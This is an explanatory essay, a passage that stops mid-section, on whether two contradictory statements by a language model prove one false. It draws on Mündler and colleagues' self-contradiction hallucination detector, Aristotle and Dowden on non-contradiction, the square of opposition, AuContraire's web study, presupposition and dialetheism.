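# When a contradiction between two statements by a language model proves that one of them is false

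## The claim that a contradiction guarantees a falsehood

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Much of what these programs write about people, places and events is true, but some of it is false and reads just as fluently. Researchers call the false or unsupported parts hallucinations.

A reader can detect a hallucination without looking anything up when a language model contradicts itself. For example, if a model writes in one place that a man was born in 1955 and in another that he was born in 1960, a reader who has never heard of him knows that at least one of the years is wrong. We call this inference, from two conflicting statements to the falsehood of at least one, the guarantee. The more obvious way to find hallucinations is for a person or a second program to check each sentence against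 an encyclopedia or the web, but this is slow and fails when the fact isn't online.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, built a hallucination detector on the guarantee that at least one of two contradictory statements is false. They had ChatGPT and three other models of that year write short encyclopedia-style descriptions, then checked whether each model contradicted itself when it wrote a sentence again. The share of sentences that produced at least one contradiction ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Those rates are specific to the 2023 models, but the reasons for wanting such a method still apply. In 35.2% of ChatGPT's self-contradictions, neither Wikipedia nor a web search could settle the disputed detail. The method also needs only two sentences to find a contradiction, whereas some earlier detectors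 compared a sentence with tens of alternatives.

### How the pipeline makes and judges a pair

The procedure uses a generator, which writes the text, and a judge, which is the model or person that decides whether two statements contradict each other. The same model can do both, as ChatGPT did in many of the experiments.

The pipeline starts with the request "Please tell me about" and the name of a person or thing. The generator answers with a description, on average seven to twelve sentences long. A small extraction program, CompactIE, then goes through the description sentence by sentence and pulls out triples of a subject, a relation and an object. In a sentence about someone's birth, the subject might be "He", the relation "was born", and the object a date.

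Next the pipeline replaces the triple's object with a blank. It gives the generator this triple, the name of the person or thing described, and the part of the description that came before the sentence. The generator has to write a next sentence that fills the blank and adds as little else as possible. The subject and relation keep the new sentence on the same topic as the old one, and the blank allows a different answer. Mündler and colleagues found fewer contradictions when they used looser or tighter instructions.

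The judge now receives the name, the earlier part of the description and the two sentences. It must explain whether the sentences contradict each other before it answers Yes or No. When ChatGPT explained first, it caught 83.2% of the contradictions that human annotators had found, compared with 65.4% when it had to answer immediately. If the answer is Yes, the pipeline prompts the judge again to rewrite the original sentence without the disputed information. The pipeline repeats this process three times and deletes any sentence that the judge still finds contradictory.

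The judge's task closely resembles natural language inference (NLI), a standard language-processing task in which a program labels a pair of texts as entailment (the first text makes the second true), contradiction, or neutral. The judge, however, has only two labels, is given the surrounding description, and compares two sentences from the same generator.

Mündler and colleagues illustrate the steps with William T. Freeman, a professor at MIT. ChatGPT introduced him as a renowned researcher in artificial intelligence and computer vision, then wrote, "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States." The pipeline kept "He" and "was born", hid the rest of the sentence, and prompted ChatGPT again. This time it wrote, "He was born in 1960." Asked to judge whether the two sentences contradicted each other, ChatGPT explained that the two birth years could not both be true and answered Yes.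 The sentence was then rewritten to keep only the country of birth. None of these steps involved looking anything up. When Mündler and colleagues checked Freeman's Wikipedia page, it gave 1957 as his birth year, so both of ChatGPT's sentences were false.

A contradiction guarantees that at least one of the two sentences is false, but it doesn't show which one, or whether the other is true. Mündler and colleagues report that both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's self-contradictions. That figure may be too high, because their annotators marked a sentence as factual if they found supporting text online and as non-factual otherwise, so some of these pairs may contain a true sentence for which they found no support.

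In the opposite case, the original sentence is right and only the second is wrong, and removing the contradiction can make the text worse. Vicuna-13B correctly wrote that the television series *Black Mirror* debuted on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix. Asked again, it placed the 2011 debut on Netflix. The judge detected the conflict, and the rewritten sentence mentions only the move to Netflix. Mündler and colleagues argue that removing the conflicting information from a contradictory pair always reduces the amount of falsehood, which is true of the pair taken together. But the second sentence was generated only for the test, so the revision removed a true statement and no false one from the text a reader would see.

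Finding no contradiction is only weak evidence that a model's statements are true because, as Mündler and colleagues concede, a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### What the cited logic textbook says

Mündler and colleagues write that a self-contradiction is "guaranteed to reveal non-factuality", because two contradicting sentences cannot both be correct. They add that the two sentences must describe the same subject, and they use the request with the blank to ensure this. They cite chapter 9 of *Logical Reasoning* (2011), an introductory textbook by the philosopher Bradley Dowden, for the logic.

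Dowden's chapter *Consistency and Inconsistency* contains the claim that a contradiction guarantees a falsehood. If one person says that everyone left the room, and another says that a certain woman is still in it, then "one or both of the conflicting claims must fail to be true". But Dowden adds a number of provisos, several of them in footnotes and exercises.

Statements are inconsistent if they cannot all be true, assuming that their words keep their normal meanings throughout. Dowden notes that if words could change meaning in mid-passage, there would never be any inconsistency. Inconsistency also depends on background assumptions. "Everybody left the room" and "John is still in the room" conflict only if John is a person and not, for example, a teddy bear. In an exercise where one sentence calls a senator's wife interesting and the other denies that the senator has a wife, Dowden tells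 the student to assume that "the senator" is the same person in both. He also advises against concluding that someone who says it is raining and it is not has contradicted themselves, since it may be raining in one place and not in another.

Dowden also separates two relations that everyday English does not distinguish. "The house is all green" and "The house is not all green" are contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them is true. "The house is all green" and "The house is all blue" are contraries. They cannot both be true, but they are both false if the house is white. The two birth years given for Freeman are contraries, so both would be wrong if Freeman was born in 1957. Either relation guarantees at least one falsehood, because contraries and contradictories can never both be true.

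The citation therefore supports the guarantee for pairs of statements that meet Dowden's provisos, but no logic textbook could settle whether a given pair from a given model meets them. Dowden also cautions that when two people contradict each other, one of them said something false, but it does not follow that anyone lied. Similarly, when the guarantee applies to two statements by a language model, it shows that one is false but not what produced it.

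### The argument in seven premises

A *statement* is a sentence as the model produced it on a given occasion. A *proposition* is what a statement means once its references, time and context are fixed. Propositions, rather than statements, are true or false. On its own, the statement "He was born in 1960" could be about many men, but in ChatGPT's description it expresses the proposition that William T. Freeman, the MIT professor, was born in 1960. Two propositions form a *strict contradiction* if they cannot both be true in any possible situation, given agreed background facts (for instance, that people are born only once). Two statements form an *apparent contradiction* if they look incompatible although their propositions can both be true.

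The argument for the guarantee starts with a pair of statements for which a judge has answered Yes, and it has seven premises. In these premises, "predicate" means whatever a statement says about its subject, such as "was born in 1960".

1. Each statement expresses a definite proposition.
2. Both propositions have the same subject.
3. Both apply to that subject at the same time, in the same context and in the same respect.
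4. The two predicates exclude each other: nothing can satisfy both at one time and in one respect.
5. Both statements are assertions without reserve, so that each is true only if the subject really satisfies the predicate.
6. The judge's Yes amounts to the claim that all of the above holds for this pair, and the judge is right.
7. No proposition is true together with its negation.

The premises imply that at least one of the two statements is false, and possibly both. Let *s* be the subject, *F* the predicate in one statement and *G* the predicate in the other. Because the judge is right, premises 1 to 5 hold for the pair. Suppose both statements are true. Since both are definite and unreserved, *s* is *F* and *s* is *G*. Both statements are about the same *s*, at the same time and in the same respect, and nothing that is *G* can also be *F* at that time and in that respect. So *s* is *F*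 and *s* is not *F*, which contradicts the last premise. The two statements therefore cannot both be true.

The proof fails if any one of the first five premises is removed, both from the list and from what the judge has to get right. In each case, some pair of statements satisfies the remaining premises even though both statements can be true.

| Missing premise | Example pair | How both can be true |
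|---|---|---|
| 1. Definite proposition | "All real televisions are appliances." / "Some real televisions are appliances." | "Some" can mean "at least one" or "some but not all"; only the latter conflicts with "all". |
| 2. Same subject | "Freeman was born in 1955." / "Freeman was born in 1960." | There are two people called Freeman. |
| 3. Same time, context and respect | "It is raining." / "It is not raining." | The statements are about different towns, or different days. |
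| 4. Predicates that exclude each other | "He was born in 1955." / "He was born in the United States." | One man can satisfy both predicates. |
| 5. Assertion without reserve | "He may have been born in 1955." / "He was born in 1960." | The first statement claims only that 1955 is a possibility on some body of evidence. |

(The pair about televisions is Dowden's, and his verdict is that one cannot tell whether it is inconsistent until one knows which "some" the speaker meant.)

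Unlike the premise about the judge, the other premises about the pair describe the two statements. Someone who already knew that those premises held would not need a judge. A detection program has only the judge's Yes, and it can infer facts about the pair from that Yes only if the judge is reliable, because a careless judge can answer Yes to every row of the table.

A judge's error undermines the guarantee only when it reports a contradiction that isn't there. Mündler and colleagues give an example of the opposite error. ChatGPT had written that the musician Diane Arkenstone was born in Nebraska and, on the second request, that she was born in California. Vicuna-13B, as judge, found no contradiction. Its reasons included that both are states in the United States, and that she might have been born in one and moved to the other. A detector that makes many such errors will miss many contradictions.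 But a missed contradiction doesn't lead anyone to infer a falsehood that isn't there, so it doesn't affect the guarantee.

Mistaken Yeses lower a detector's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. Whether a flag is correct depends on what it means. It can mean "these two statements contradict each other" or "at least one of these statements is false", and a pair can contain a falsehood without being contradictory. Dowden gives the example of "Abraham Lincoln is my mother" and "Abraham Lincoln is your mother", which are both false but consistent, since he could have been the mother of both. Flagging this pair would be wrong under the first meaning but correct under the second. Mündler and colleagues report a precision of 84.2% for detecting contradictions, measured when ChatGPT judged pairs that it had written itself.

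Premise 7 is the law of non-contradiction. A few logicians dispute it, but the first six premises cause almost all the problems that detection programs encounter.

### Aristotle's qualifications

Most of those six are very old. The classic statement of the law of non-contradiction, in Book IV of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, includes conditions. Aristotle writes that the same attribute cannot belong and not belong to the same subject "at the same time" and "in the same respect". Knowing that opponents in debate would look for loopholes, he adds that one must also presuppose "any further qualifications which might be added". A little later, he says that the same thing can be and not be a man if one group of people uses the name "man" for what another group calls "not-man", but that the law is about things rather than names.

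The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* gives a modern example of the same point. Someone can be a pitcher and not a pitcher if the word means a baseball player the first time and a jug the second. The entry distinguishes three versions of the law in Aristotle. The first is about things and their attributes, the second is about what a person can believe, and the third says that opposite assertions are never true at the same time. Premise 7 is closest to the third. The version about belief is the most doubtful, since people plainly do hold inconsistent beliefs, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

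Logicians today usually write the law as ¬(Φ ∧ ¬Φ), "not both Φ and not-Φ". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) points out that this formula leaves out the modal and temporal qualifications that Aristotle took as understood. The omission is harmless as long as Φ stands for a complete proposition, with its subject, time and respect already settled. Two sentences taken directly from a language model don't yet meet that condition, so the argument needs the premises about subject, time, context and respect.

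Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations*, a handbook on bad arguments, gives the fullest list of conditions for a real contradiction. The sophists, who were professional debaters, made a show of catching people in contradictions, and Aristotle wanted to separate real refutations from sham ones. In Part 5, he says that a real refutation contradicts one and the same attribute, "not merely the name, but the reality", and does so "in the same respect and relation and manner and time" as the original assertion. If any of these conditions is missing, the refutation is only apparent. For example, two is both double and not double, because it is double one but not double three. A thing may also be double in length but not in breadth, or double now but not later.

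In Part 1 he gives a reason why people fall for this. We cannot bring the things themselves into a discussion, so we use names in their place, as people doing sums use counters, and we suppose that what happens with the names also happens with the things. But there are finitely many names and infinitely many things, so a single name must have several meanings, and anyone who looks only at the names will see contradictions where there are none.

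A judge model has only the names to go on, and the condition about respects can be hard for it to apply. In an example from Mündler and colleagues, Llama2-70B-Chat wrote that Prince Albert of Saxe-Altenburg "was known for his conservative views and his support for the Austrian monarchy", and also that he was known for liberal policies and support for the arts. Both sentences could be true, since a prince could be known as conservative about the monarchy and liberal about trade or schooling, just as a thing can be double in length and not in breadth. But ChatGPT judged them contradictory and had one of them removed, and Mündler and colleagues also count the pair as a self-contradiction, one that no online text can settle. The description may still be false, since much else in it looks doubtful, but these two sentences do not prove it.

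Aristotle's own remedy, in Part 26, is for the person under attack to compare the conclusion with its contradictory and check whether both involve the same attribute in the same respect, relation, manner and time. If the questioner asks at the outset whether the same thing can be both double and not double, the person should grant that it can, but not in the way that would count as a refutation. Mündler and colleagues ask their judge whether two statements are contradictory. Their request names the subject and includes the preceding text, which helps fix the reference and the context, but it doesn't mention respect, relation or time, so the judge has to consider these without being prompted.

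## Which kinds of conflict rule out that both statements are true

Logicians recognise a third kind of opposition between propositions, besides Dowden's contradictories (exactly one is true) and contraries (not both true, but possibly both false). *Subcontraries* may both be true, but cannot both be false.

The moons of the solar system provide an example of each.

- "Every planet has a moon" and "Some planet has no moon" are contradictories. Mercury has no moon, so the second is true and the first is false.
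- "Every planet has a moon" and "No planet has a moon" are contraries. Both are false, because Earth has a moon and Mercury has none.
- "Some planet has a moon" and "Some planet has no moon" are subcontraries. Both are true.

The table shows which combinations of truth and falsehood each relation allows.

| First statement | Second statement | Contradictories | Contraries | Subcontraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
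| true | true | impossible | impossible | possible |
| true | false | possible | possible | possible |
| false | true | possible | possible | possible |
| false | false | impossible | possible | impossible |

These relations come from the square of opposition, a very old scheme that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* presents as a short list of theses about "every", "no" and "some". Two statements are guaranteed to include a false one if they can't both be true, which is the top row of the table, so subcontraries don't provide the guarantee. The bottom row, whether both can be false, matters for concluding that the other statement is true. Contraries can both be false, so they don't support that conclusion. The encyclopedia quotes the medieval logician Peter of Spain's rule for contraries: if one is true the other is false, "but not vice versa".

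### Why most conflicts between model statements are contraries

When the generator in Mündler and colleagues' pipeline fills the blank with a conflicting answer, it normally gives a different value for the same relation, such as Nebraska and California as Diane Arkenstone's birthplace. Both answers may be wrong, since she could have been born in another state. Such pairs are contraries, like Freeman's two birth years.

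A pair of contradictories could arise in two ways. The relation might have only two possible values, or one sentence might simply deny the other. But a generator that has to fill a blank with a date, a place or a name has little occasion to write a denial. The conclusion from a typical conflict is therefore "at least one is false" and never "exactly one is false". If a reader looks up Freeman and finds that he was not born in 1955, this is no evidence for 1960. (How often both statements turn out to be false is a question for the later section on precision.)

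Even adding "not" to a sentence doesn't always produce its contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who say "I don't like prunes" usually mean that they dislike them. If a model writes that critics liked a film and later that critics did not like it, most readers will take the second sentence to mean that critics disliked it. On that reading the two sentences are contraries, and both are false if the critics were indifferent. At least one of the sentences is false on either reading, but only the literal reading guarantees that one is true.

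### "Some" and "all"

If a model writes "Some of the students passed" and then, on a second request, "All of the students passed," many readers would see a conflict. Dowden held that with such pairs one must first find out what the speaker meant by "some." Logicians more commonly hold that "some" always means "at least one," and that the first sentence suggests "not all" without stating it.

The suggestion comes from what people expect of a cooperative speaker. Someone who knew that every student had passed would normally say so, and a listener who hears only "some" concludes that not all of them did. Philosophers of language call this kind of suggestion an implicature. One test for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it without taking anything back. A speaker can do this by saying "Some of the students passed; in fact, all of them did", but someone who says "None of the students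 passed; in fact, all of them did" has taken back the first claim. In a footnote to *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) notes a related case, that "some men" suggests more than one man and "a man" suggests only one, and he sets both suggestions aside when he defines what the phrases mean.

If "some" means "at least one", "Some of the students passed" and "All of the students passed" are both true when all of them passed, so the pair doesn't prove that either statement is false. The first may be misleading in that case, but it is still true. "Only some of the students passed" entails that not all of them did, so it is a contrary of "All of the students passed". The two can't both be true, though both are false if everyone failed. "Some passed" and "Some did not pass" are subcontraries, which can both be true. Aristotle, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, calls such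 pairs "only verbally opposed".

Number words often raise the same problem in biographies. Anyone with three children also has two children, so "She has two children" and "She has three children" are compatible if "two" means "at least two". Linguists disagree about whether "no more than two" is part of the word's meaning or another implicature. Nearly every reader of an encyclopedia entry would take "two" to mean "exactly two", in which case the statements can't both be true. But this conflict depends on a convention of the genre, unlike a conflict between two birth years.

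### Conflicts that depend on background knowledge

"He was born in 1955" and "He was born in 1960" are incompatible because people are born only once. Neither sentence mentions this fact, and the two contain no negation or pair of opposite words. *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not* (Ritter, Downey and colleagues, 2008) gives a formula for conflicts of this kind, in which T and H are the two statements and K is a body of background knowledge. A ⊨ B ("A entails B") means that B is true in every situation in which A is true.

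In the simplest conflicts T ⊨ ¬H, so that the truth of the first statement is enough to make the second false. "The house is green" and "The house is not green" are like this. In most others T and H are consistent on their own, and a contradiction arises only when K is added:

((K ∧ T) ⊨ ¬H) ∨ ((K ∧ H) ⊨ ¬T)

The formula means that background knowledge together with one of the statements entails that the other is false. In standard logic, its two halves are equivalent because each holds exactly when K, T and H cannot all be true.

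Ritter and colleagues' example is the pair "Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Mozart was born in Vienna". To find the contradiction, a program must know three things. "Mozart" refers to the same person in both sentences, "was born in" is a functional relation, and Salzburg and Vienna are incompatible locations. A *functional relation* gives each subject only one value. In symbols, R is functional if

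∀x, y₁, y₂: R(x, y₁) ∧ R(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

which means that whenever x stands in the relation R to both y₁ and y₂, these are the same thing. Now suppose that both sentences about Mozart are true. Since they are about one man, and a man has only one birthplace, Salzburg and Vienna would have to be the same place. They are not, so at least one sentence is false. If "visited" replaces "was born in", the argument breaks down at the second step, because a person can visit any number of cities. "Mozart visited Salzburg" and "Mozart visited Vienna" have the same grammar as the sentences about his birth and don't conflict at all.

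The guarantee also depends on K. The formula establishes only that K, T and H are not all true, so we can conclude that T or H is false only if we are sure of K. A judge that wrongly assumed people marry only once would find a contradiction between "She married in 1990" and "She married in 1998", but both statements could be true of someone who married twice. In the argument with seven premises, premise 2 covers the fact that both sentences are about one Mozart, and premise 4, which requires predicates that exclude each other, covers the other two facts.

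### Apparent contradictions on 117 million web pages

Ritter and colleagues wanted to know how often sentence pairs that look contradictory really are. They collected their pairs automatically from ordinary web text, whereas earlier researchers had tested their programs on hand-picked pairs, with roughly as many contradictory pairs as consistent ones.

They started with 117 million web pages, from which a program called TextRunner had extracted simple assertions in the form of triples, as CompactIE does for Mündler and colleagues. They kept the 1,000 most frequent relations, which accounted for 1.2 million assertions. Their own system, AuContraire, then had to work out which relations were functional. It did so from the spread of values that the web gave for each subject:

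| Relation and subject | Values found, with number of extractions |
|---|---|
| "was born in", Mozart | Salzburg 66, Germany 3, Vienna 1 |
| "was born in", John Adams | Braintree 12, Quincy 10, Worcester 8 |
| "lived in", Mozart | Vienna 20, Prague 13, Salzburg 5 |

If a relation is functional and the name belongs to one person, a single value should dominate, with a few errors around it. If *n* is the number of extractions for a subject, *k* the number that give the most common value, and *p* the probability that an extraction is correct, AuContraire treats the chance of that result as binomial:

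P(k, n) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. It compares this with the chance of the same result when several values are correct, in which case *k* tends to be smaller.

A relation can have several values for one name because the relation is non-functional, meaning that one subject can have several true values, or because the name is ambiguous. "Lived in" has many values for Mozart because people move house, but "was born in" has several for John Adams because there were several men called John Adams. To separate these explanations, AuContraire alternates between scoring relations and scoring names. It scores each relation by averaging over subjects, giving less weight to names that seem ambiguous, and then scores each name by averaging over relations, giving less weight to relations that seem non-functional. The scores settled after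 five rounds.

Ritter and colleagues took the 20 relations with the highest scores, including "was born in", "died in" and "was founded by". Only 75% of them were functional. The web data contained about 6,000 cases in which a subject had more than one value for one of these relations. The researchers discarded any subject with more than 20 different values, because such a name almost certainly belonged to several people, and checked a tenth of the cases by hand. This sample contained 567 combinations of subject and relation, with 8,844 pairs of assertions that looked contradictory. They read the original sentences for each pair and, if those didn't settle the matter, consulted the source pages, Wikipedia and search results.

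Only 110 of the 8,844 pairs (1.2%) were genuine contradictions. Ritter and colleagues describe four main sources of the false contradictions.

| Source | Example | How both can be true |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Mozart died of renal failure / of kidney failure | The two phrases name one condition. |
| Part and whole | Mozart was born in Salzburg / in Austria | The city is in the country. |
| Mismatched types of value | Turing was born in 1912 / in London | One value is a date and the other a place. |
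| Ambiguous names | John Sutherland was born in 1827 / in 1878 | There may be two men called John Sutherland. |

The 1.2% figure does not estimate how often a language model's apparent contradictions are real, because it is a percentage of pairs. A subject with two values yields one pair, while a subject with 20 yields 190. Ambiguous names tend to have many values, so they contribute far more than their share of pairs. The assertions also came from unrelated web pages, whereas in Mündler and colleagues' work one generator wrote both sentences, given the same name and preceding text.

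False contradictions can still arise in the pipeline from the other sources. In Freeman's case, ChatGPT could have filled the blank with a place instead, and "He was born in Massachusetts" would have been compatible with the date and country in the original sentence. The generator might also write "Austria" the first time and "Salzburg" the second. The pipeline depends on the judge to classify such answers as compatible.

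AuContraire filtered pairs by estimating how likely each was to be a genuine contradiction. The estimate combined lists of synonyms and place names, the type of each value, and the system's scores for relations and names. At the setting with the best balance between precision and coverage, 48% of the pairs it flagged were genuine contradictions, and it found 29% of the contradictions in the sample. On an artificial set in which half the pairs were genuine contradictions, its precision was 92% and it found 51% of the contradictions. Ritter and colleagues conclude that the hand-balanced test sets used in earlier work had made the task look much easier than it is on natural text.

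Ambiguous names caused 49% of the false contradictions that got through the filter, missing part-whole knowledge 34%, missing synonyms 14% and extraction errors 3%. The shares may be different among all 8,734 false contradictions. One reason the filter missed some was that the system's list of places contained only 41% of the places in the data, and many of its matches were to another place with the same name.

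A current language model used as a judge can recognise that Salzburg is in Austria without such a list, so missing knowledge of geography and synonyms should cause fewer errors today than in 2008. But a judge cannot use general knowledge to determine whether two mentions of "John Sutherland" refer to the same man if the statements give no other details about him.

### Rounded numbers and levels of detail

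Salzburg and Austria are both correct answers to where Mozart was born, even though Ritter and colleagues call "was born in" a functional relation. A functional relation allows only one value for each subject, and Salzburg and Austria are different values. A birth happens in only one spot, but many expressions describe that spot correctly, some more precisely than others. "Was born in" therefore behaves like a functional relation only when the two values are at the same level of detail, such as two cities or two countries.

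When two answers differ in their level of detail, they conflict unless the more precise one falls inside the broader one. "Born in Salzburg" entails "born in Austria", and "born on 27 January 1756" entails "born in the eighteenth century". But "born in Salzburg" and "born in France" conflict, because no part of Salzburg is in France. AuContraire applied a cruder rule, which assigned a probability of contradiction close to zero to any pair of places where one is part of the other. Ritter and colleagues note that this rule isn't valid for every kind of sentence. It fails with negation, for example, since "Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Mozart was not born in Austria" contradict each other because Salzburg is in Austria.

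Numbers work in the same way. "A marathon is 42 kilometres long" and "A marathon is 42.195 kilometres long" give different values for the same length. If both figures are meant exactly, the statements are contraries and the first is false. But most people would take "42 kilometres" as rounded to the nearest kilometre, which would make the first statement true for any length from 41.5 up to 42.5 kilometres. The official distance is in this range, so both statements are true on that reading.

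A figure *x* rounded to the nearest unit *u* covers the values from *x* − *u*/2 to *x* + *u*/2. Two figures for the same quantity strictly contradict each other only if their ranges have no value in common. The same test works when the figures are in different units. "A marathon is 26 miles long" covers lengths from 25.5 to 26.5 miles, or about 41.0 to 42.6 kilometres, which includes 42.195 kilometres.

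Readers can't always tell from a figure how far its writer rounded it. "A marathon is 40 kilometres long" is true to the nearest ten kilometres, which covers 35 to 45, but false to the nearest kilometre, which covers 39.5 to 40.5. Until we know the rounding unit, the sentence doesn't express a definite proposition, so premise 1 fails. A judge can reasonably assume that people round distances and populations but not birth years. Nobody gives a man's birth year as 1960 when he was born in 1957 because they are rounding to the nearest decade. This assumption is also part of the background knowledge in K.

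### When the subject does not exist

Suppose a model writes that a novelist's second book sold well and, when asked again, writes that it did not sell well. If she wrote only one book, it is hard to say that either statement is true, even though the two look like contradictories, exactly one of which must be true.

The standard example in philosophy is "The king of France is bald", said when France has no king. Phrases such as "the king of France" *presuppose* that the thing they describe exists, which means that people who use them normally take its existence for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on presupposition lists many other expressions that do this, including proper names. Almost any sentence in a model's biography of an invented person falsely presupposes that the person exists.

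According to Russell, "The king of France is bald" makes three claims at once: there is a king of France, there is no more than one, and he is bald. The first claim is false, so the whole sentence is false. Its negation can mean two different things, depending on how much of the sentence the "not" covers. With K for "is king of France" and B for "is bald", *Presuppositions, negation, and existence* gives the two readings as follows:

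- ∃x[Kx ∧ ∀y[Ky ↔ y = x] ∧ ¬Bx]: there is exactly one king of France, and he is not bald.
- ¬∃x[Kx ∧ ∀y[Ky ↔ y = x] ∧ Bx]: it is not the case that there is exactly one king of France and he is bald.

"The king of France is not bald" can mean either that France has a king who is not bald, or that it is not true that France has a king who is bald. When France has no king, the first reading is false and the second is true. The "not" covers only "bald" in the first reading and the entire sentence in the second, which logicians call a difference in the scope of the negation. "The king of France is bald" and its negation are contraries if the scope is narrow, and contradictories if it is wide. In either case, at least one of them is false.

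The philosopher P. F. Strawson attacked this analysis in 1950. In his view, someone who says "The king of France is bald" presupposes that there is a king rather than claiming it. If the presupposition is false, neither the sentence nor its negation is true or false. Cohen (2008), in lecture notes on the dispute, stresses that for Strawson the speaker has attributed nothing to the king, rather than attributed something falsely. Premise 1 then fails for both sentences.

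The table compares what a reader can infer from the pair without knowing whether France has a king.

| Analysis | If there is no king | What the pair proves |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, narrow scope | both false | at least one is false |
| Russell, wide scope | "bald" false, "not bald" true | exactly one is false |
| Strawson | neither is true or false | at least one is not true |

Strawson later found that not every failed presupposition has this effect. According to a summary by the publisher John Benjamins, he accepts that "Jones spent the morning at the local swimming-pool" is simply false if there is no local swimming pool. The sentence is about how Jones spent the morning, and he did not spend it there.

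Tensmeyer's *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work* reports that Russell thought the quarrel over the word "false" was "purely a verbal question". For someone checking a text, this is nearly right. A biography that discusses the sales of a book that was never written contains an error, whether or not logicians call the sentence false. On every analysis, the statement that the book was never written and the statement about its sales are not both true, so such a pair always proves that something is wrong.

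The dispute does affect where to look for the error. If the novelist's second book doesn't exist, the error is in what the two sentences share, the assumption that it exists. Mündler and colleagues' pipeline removes only the information on which the sentences disagree, so it would probably delete the claim about sales and could leave a sentence that still mentions the book.

In modern logic, a failed presupposition can leave both statements true when one says "all" and the other says "none". If a man had no children, "All of his children became musicians" and "None of his children became musicians" are both true. This is because Russell and most logicians since read "all S are P" as "if anything is an S, it is P", which is automatically true when there are no S's, as is "no S are P". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* explains that the contradictory relation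 is the only one in the square that still holds without the assumption that every category has at least one member, so "all" and "none" are then no longer contraries.

Few readers would accept either sentence about a childless man as true, which is some evidence that ordinary English is closer to Strawson's account here than to that of the logic textbooks. On any of these theories, if K includes the fact that the man had children, or that France has exactly one king, the two statements cannot both be true and at least one is false in the full sense. If that fact is in doubt, a reader can conclude only that either one of the statements or their shared presupposition is false.

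### True contradictions

The philosopher Graham Priest rejects the argument's last premise, the law of non-contradiction. His view is called *dialetheism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dialetheism* (1998) defines as the view that some sentences are true and have true negations.

The best-known candidate for a true contradiction is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then what it states is the case, so it is not true. If it is not true, then what it states is the case, so it is true. Most philosophers conclude that some step in this reasoning must be faulty, although they disagree about which. Priest accepts the reasoning and concludes that the sentence is both true and not true.

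An obvious objection to accepting any contradiction as true is that, in standard logic, a contradiction entails every statement. From *p* one can infer "*p* or *q*", and since not-*p* also holds, *q* must be true. Priest (1998) agrees that believing everything would be too much, but replies that believing some contradictions is importantly different from believing all of them. Dialetheists therefore use paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not entail every other sentence.

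A dialetheist who counts a sentence as false whenever its negation is true must say that the liar sentence and its negation are each both true and false. It is still correct that at least one of the two is false, but this no longer shows that anyone has made a mistake, because the false statement is also true. On Strawson's view, by contrast, there is still a mistake, but it is not a falsehood.

The logician David Lewis thought that no truth on any subject could have a true negation. Someone who disagrees with Lewis can still accept that a statement about ordinary facts and its negation are never both true. Dialetheists typically claim that only a few, very specific sentences are both true and false, and their main evidence comes from paradoxes of logic and set theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the logician Timothy Smiley's comparison with physics, in which dialetheism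 differs from the classical view of negation only at the margins, as special relativity differs from Newtonian mechanics. Priest himself regards contradictions as "a priori improbable", and the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom (2010) quotes him as adding that people with inconsistent views "are probably incorrect". The liar paradox needs a sentence that refers to its own truth. Statements that give two birth years for one man don't involve such a sentence, so a dialetheist has the same reason as anyone else to conclude that at least one of them is wrong.

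## Whether both statements are about the same person, thing or event

The second premise of the argument for the guarantee fails when two statements have different *referents*, meaning that they are about different people, things or events. Matching words don't rule this out, because very few English expressions refer to the same thing wherever they occur.

Names come closest to settling whether two statements are about the same thing, but different people or works can share a name, as the two John Sutherlands in Ritter and colleagues' web data may have done. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, analyse sentences that paid workers wrote to fool NLI programs. One worker had a text about *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that is a remake of a 1978 film with the same name. In 2019 the worker wrote, "Toolbox Murders is both 41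 years old and 15 years old." The program labelled this a contradiction of the text, but the text entails it, because the 1978 film was 41 years old and the 2004 film was 15.

What a pronoun refers to depends on the text around it. A description such as "the president" refers to whoever fits it in the context. "The president was born in Hawaii" was true in 2010, when Barack Obama was president, and "The president was born in New York" was true in 2018, when Donald Trump was. Two statements made on the same day can also be about different people, because companies and clubs have presidents as well as countries.

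Events are the hardest to identify, since few have names. A reader usually has to work out from the place, date and people involved whether two sentences describe the same event.

### The boat in the Pacific and the boat in the Atlantic

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard example of "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". If both sentences describe the same event, they contradict each other. If they describe different events, both can be true, and they certainly are, since boats have sunk in both oceans.

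Let S stand for "is the sinking of a boat", P for "happened in the Pacific" and A for "happened in the Atlantic". The two sentences then mean:

- ∃x(Sx ∧ Px): there was a sinking in the Pacific.
- ∃x(Sx ∧ Ax): there was a sinking in the Atlantic.

"A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" can both be true, because neither implies that there was only one sinking. A reader who sees a contradiction has assumed that both statements describe the same sinking, which couldn't have happened in both oceans. Even if they are about the same boat, both can be true, since a salvage crew could have raised it from the Pacific before it sank again in the Atlantic.

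*Reference determinacy* is the assumption that two texts are about the same entities and events. Bowman and colleagues had to decide whether to make this assumption when they built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of 570,152 labelled sentence pairs for training NLI programs. They wanted every pair to have a single correct label, so they needed one rule for all pairs, but always making the assumption and never making it both have bad consequences.

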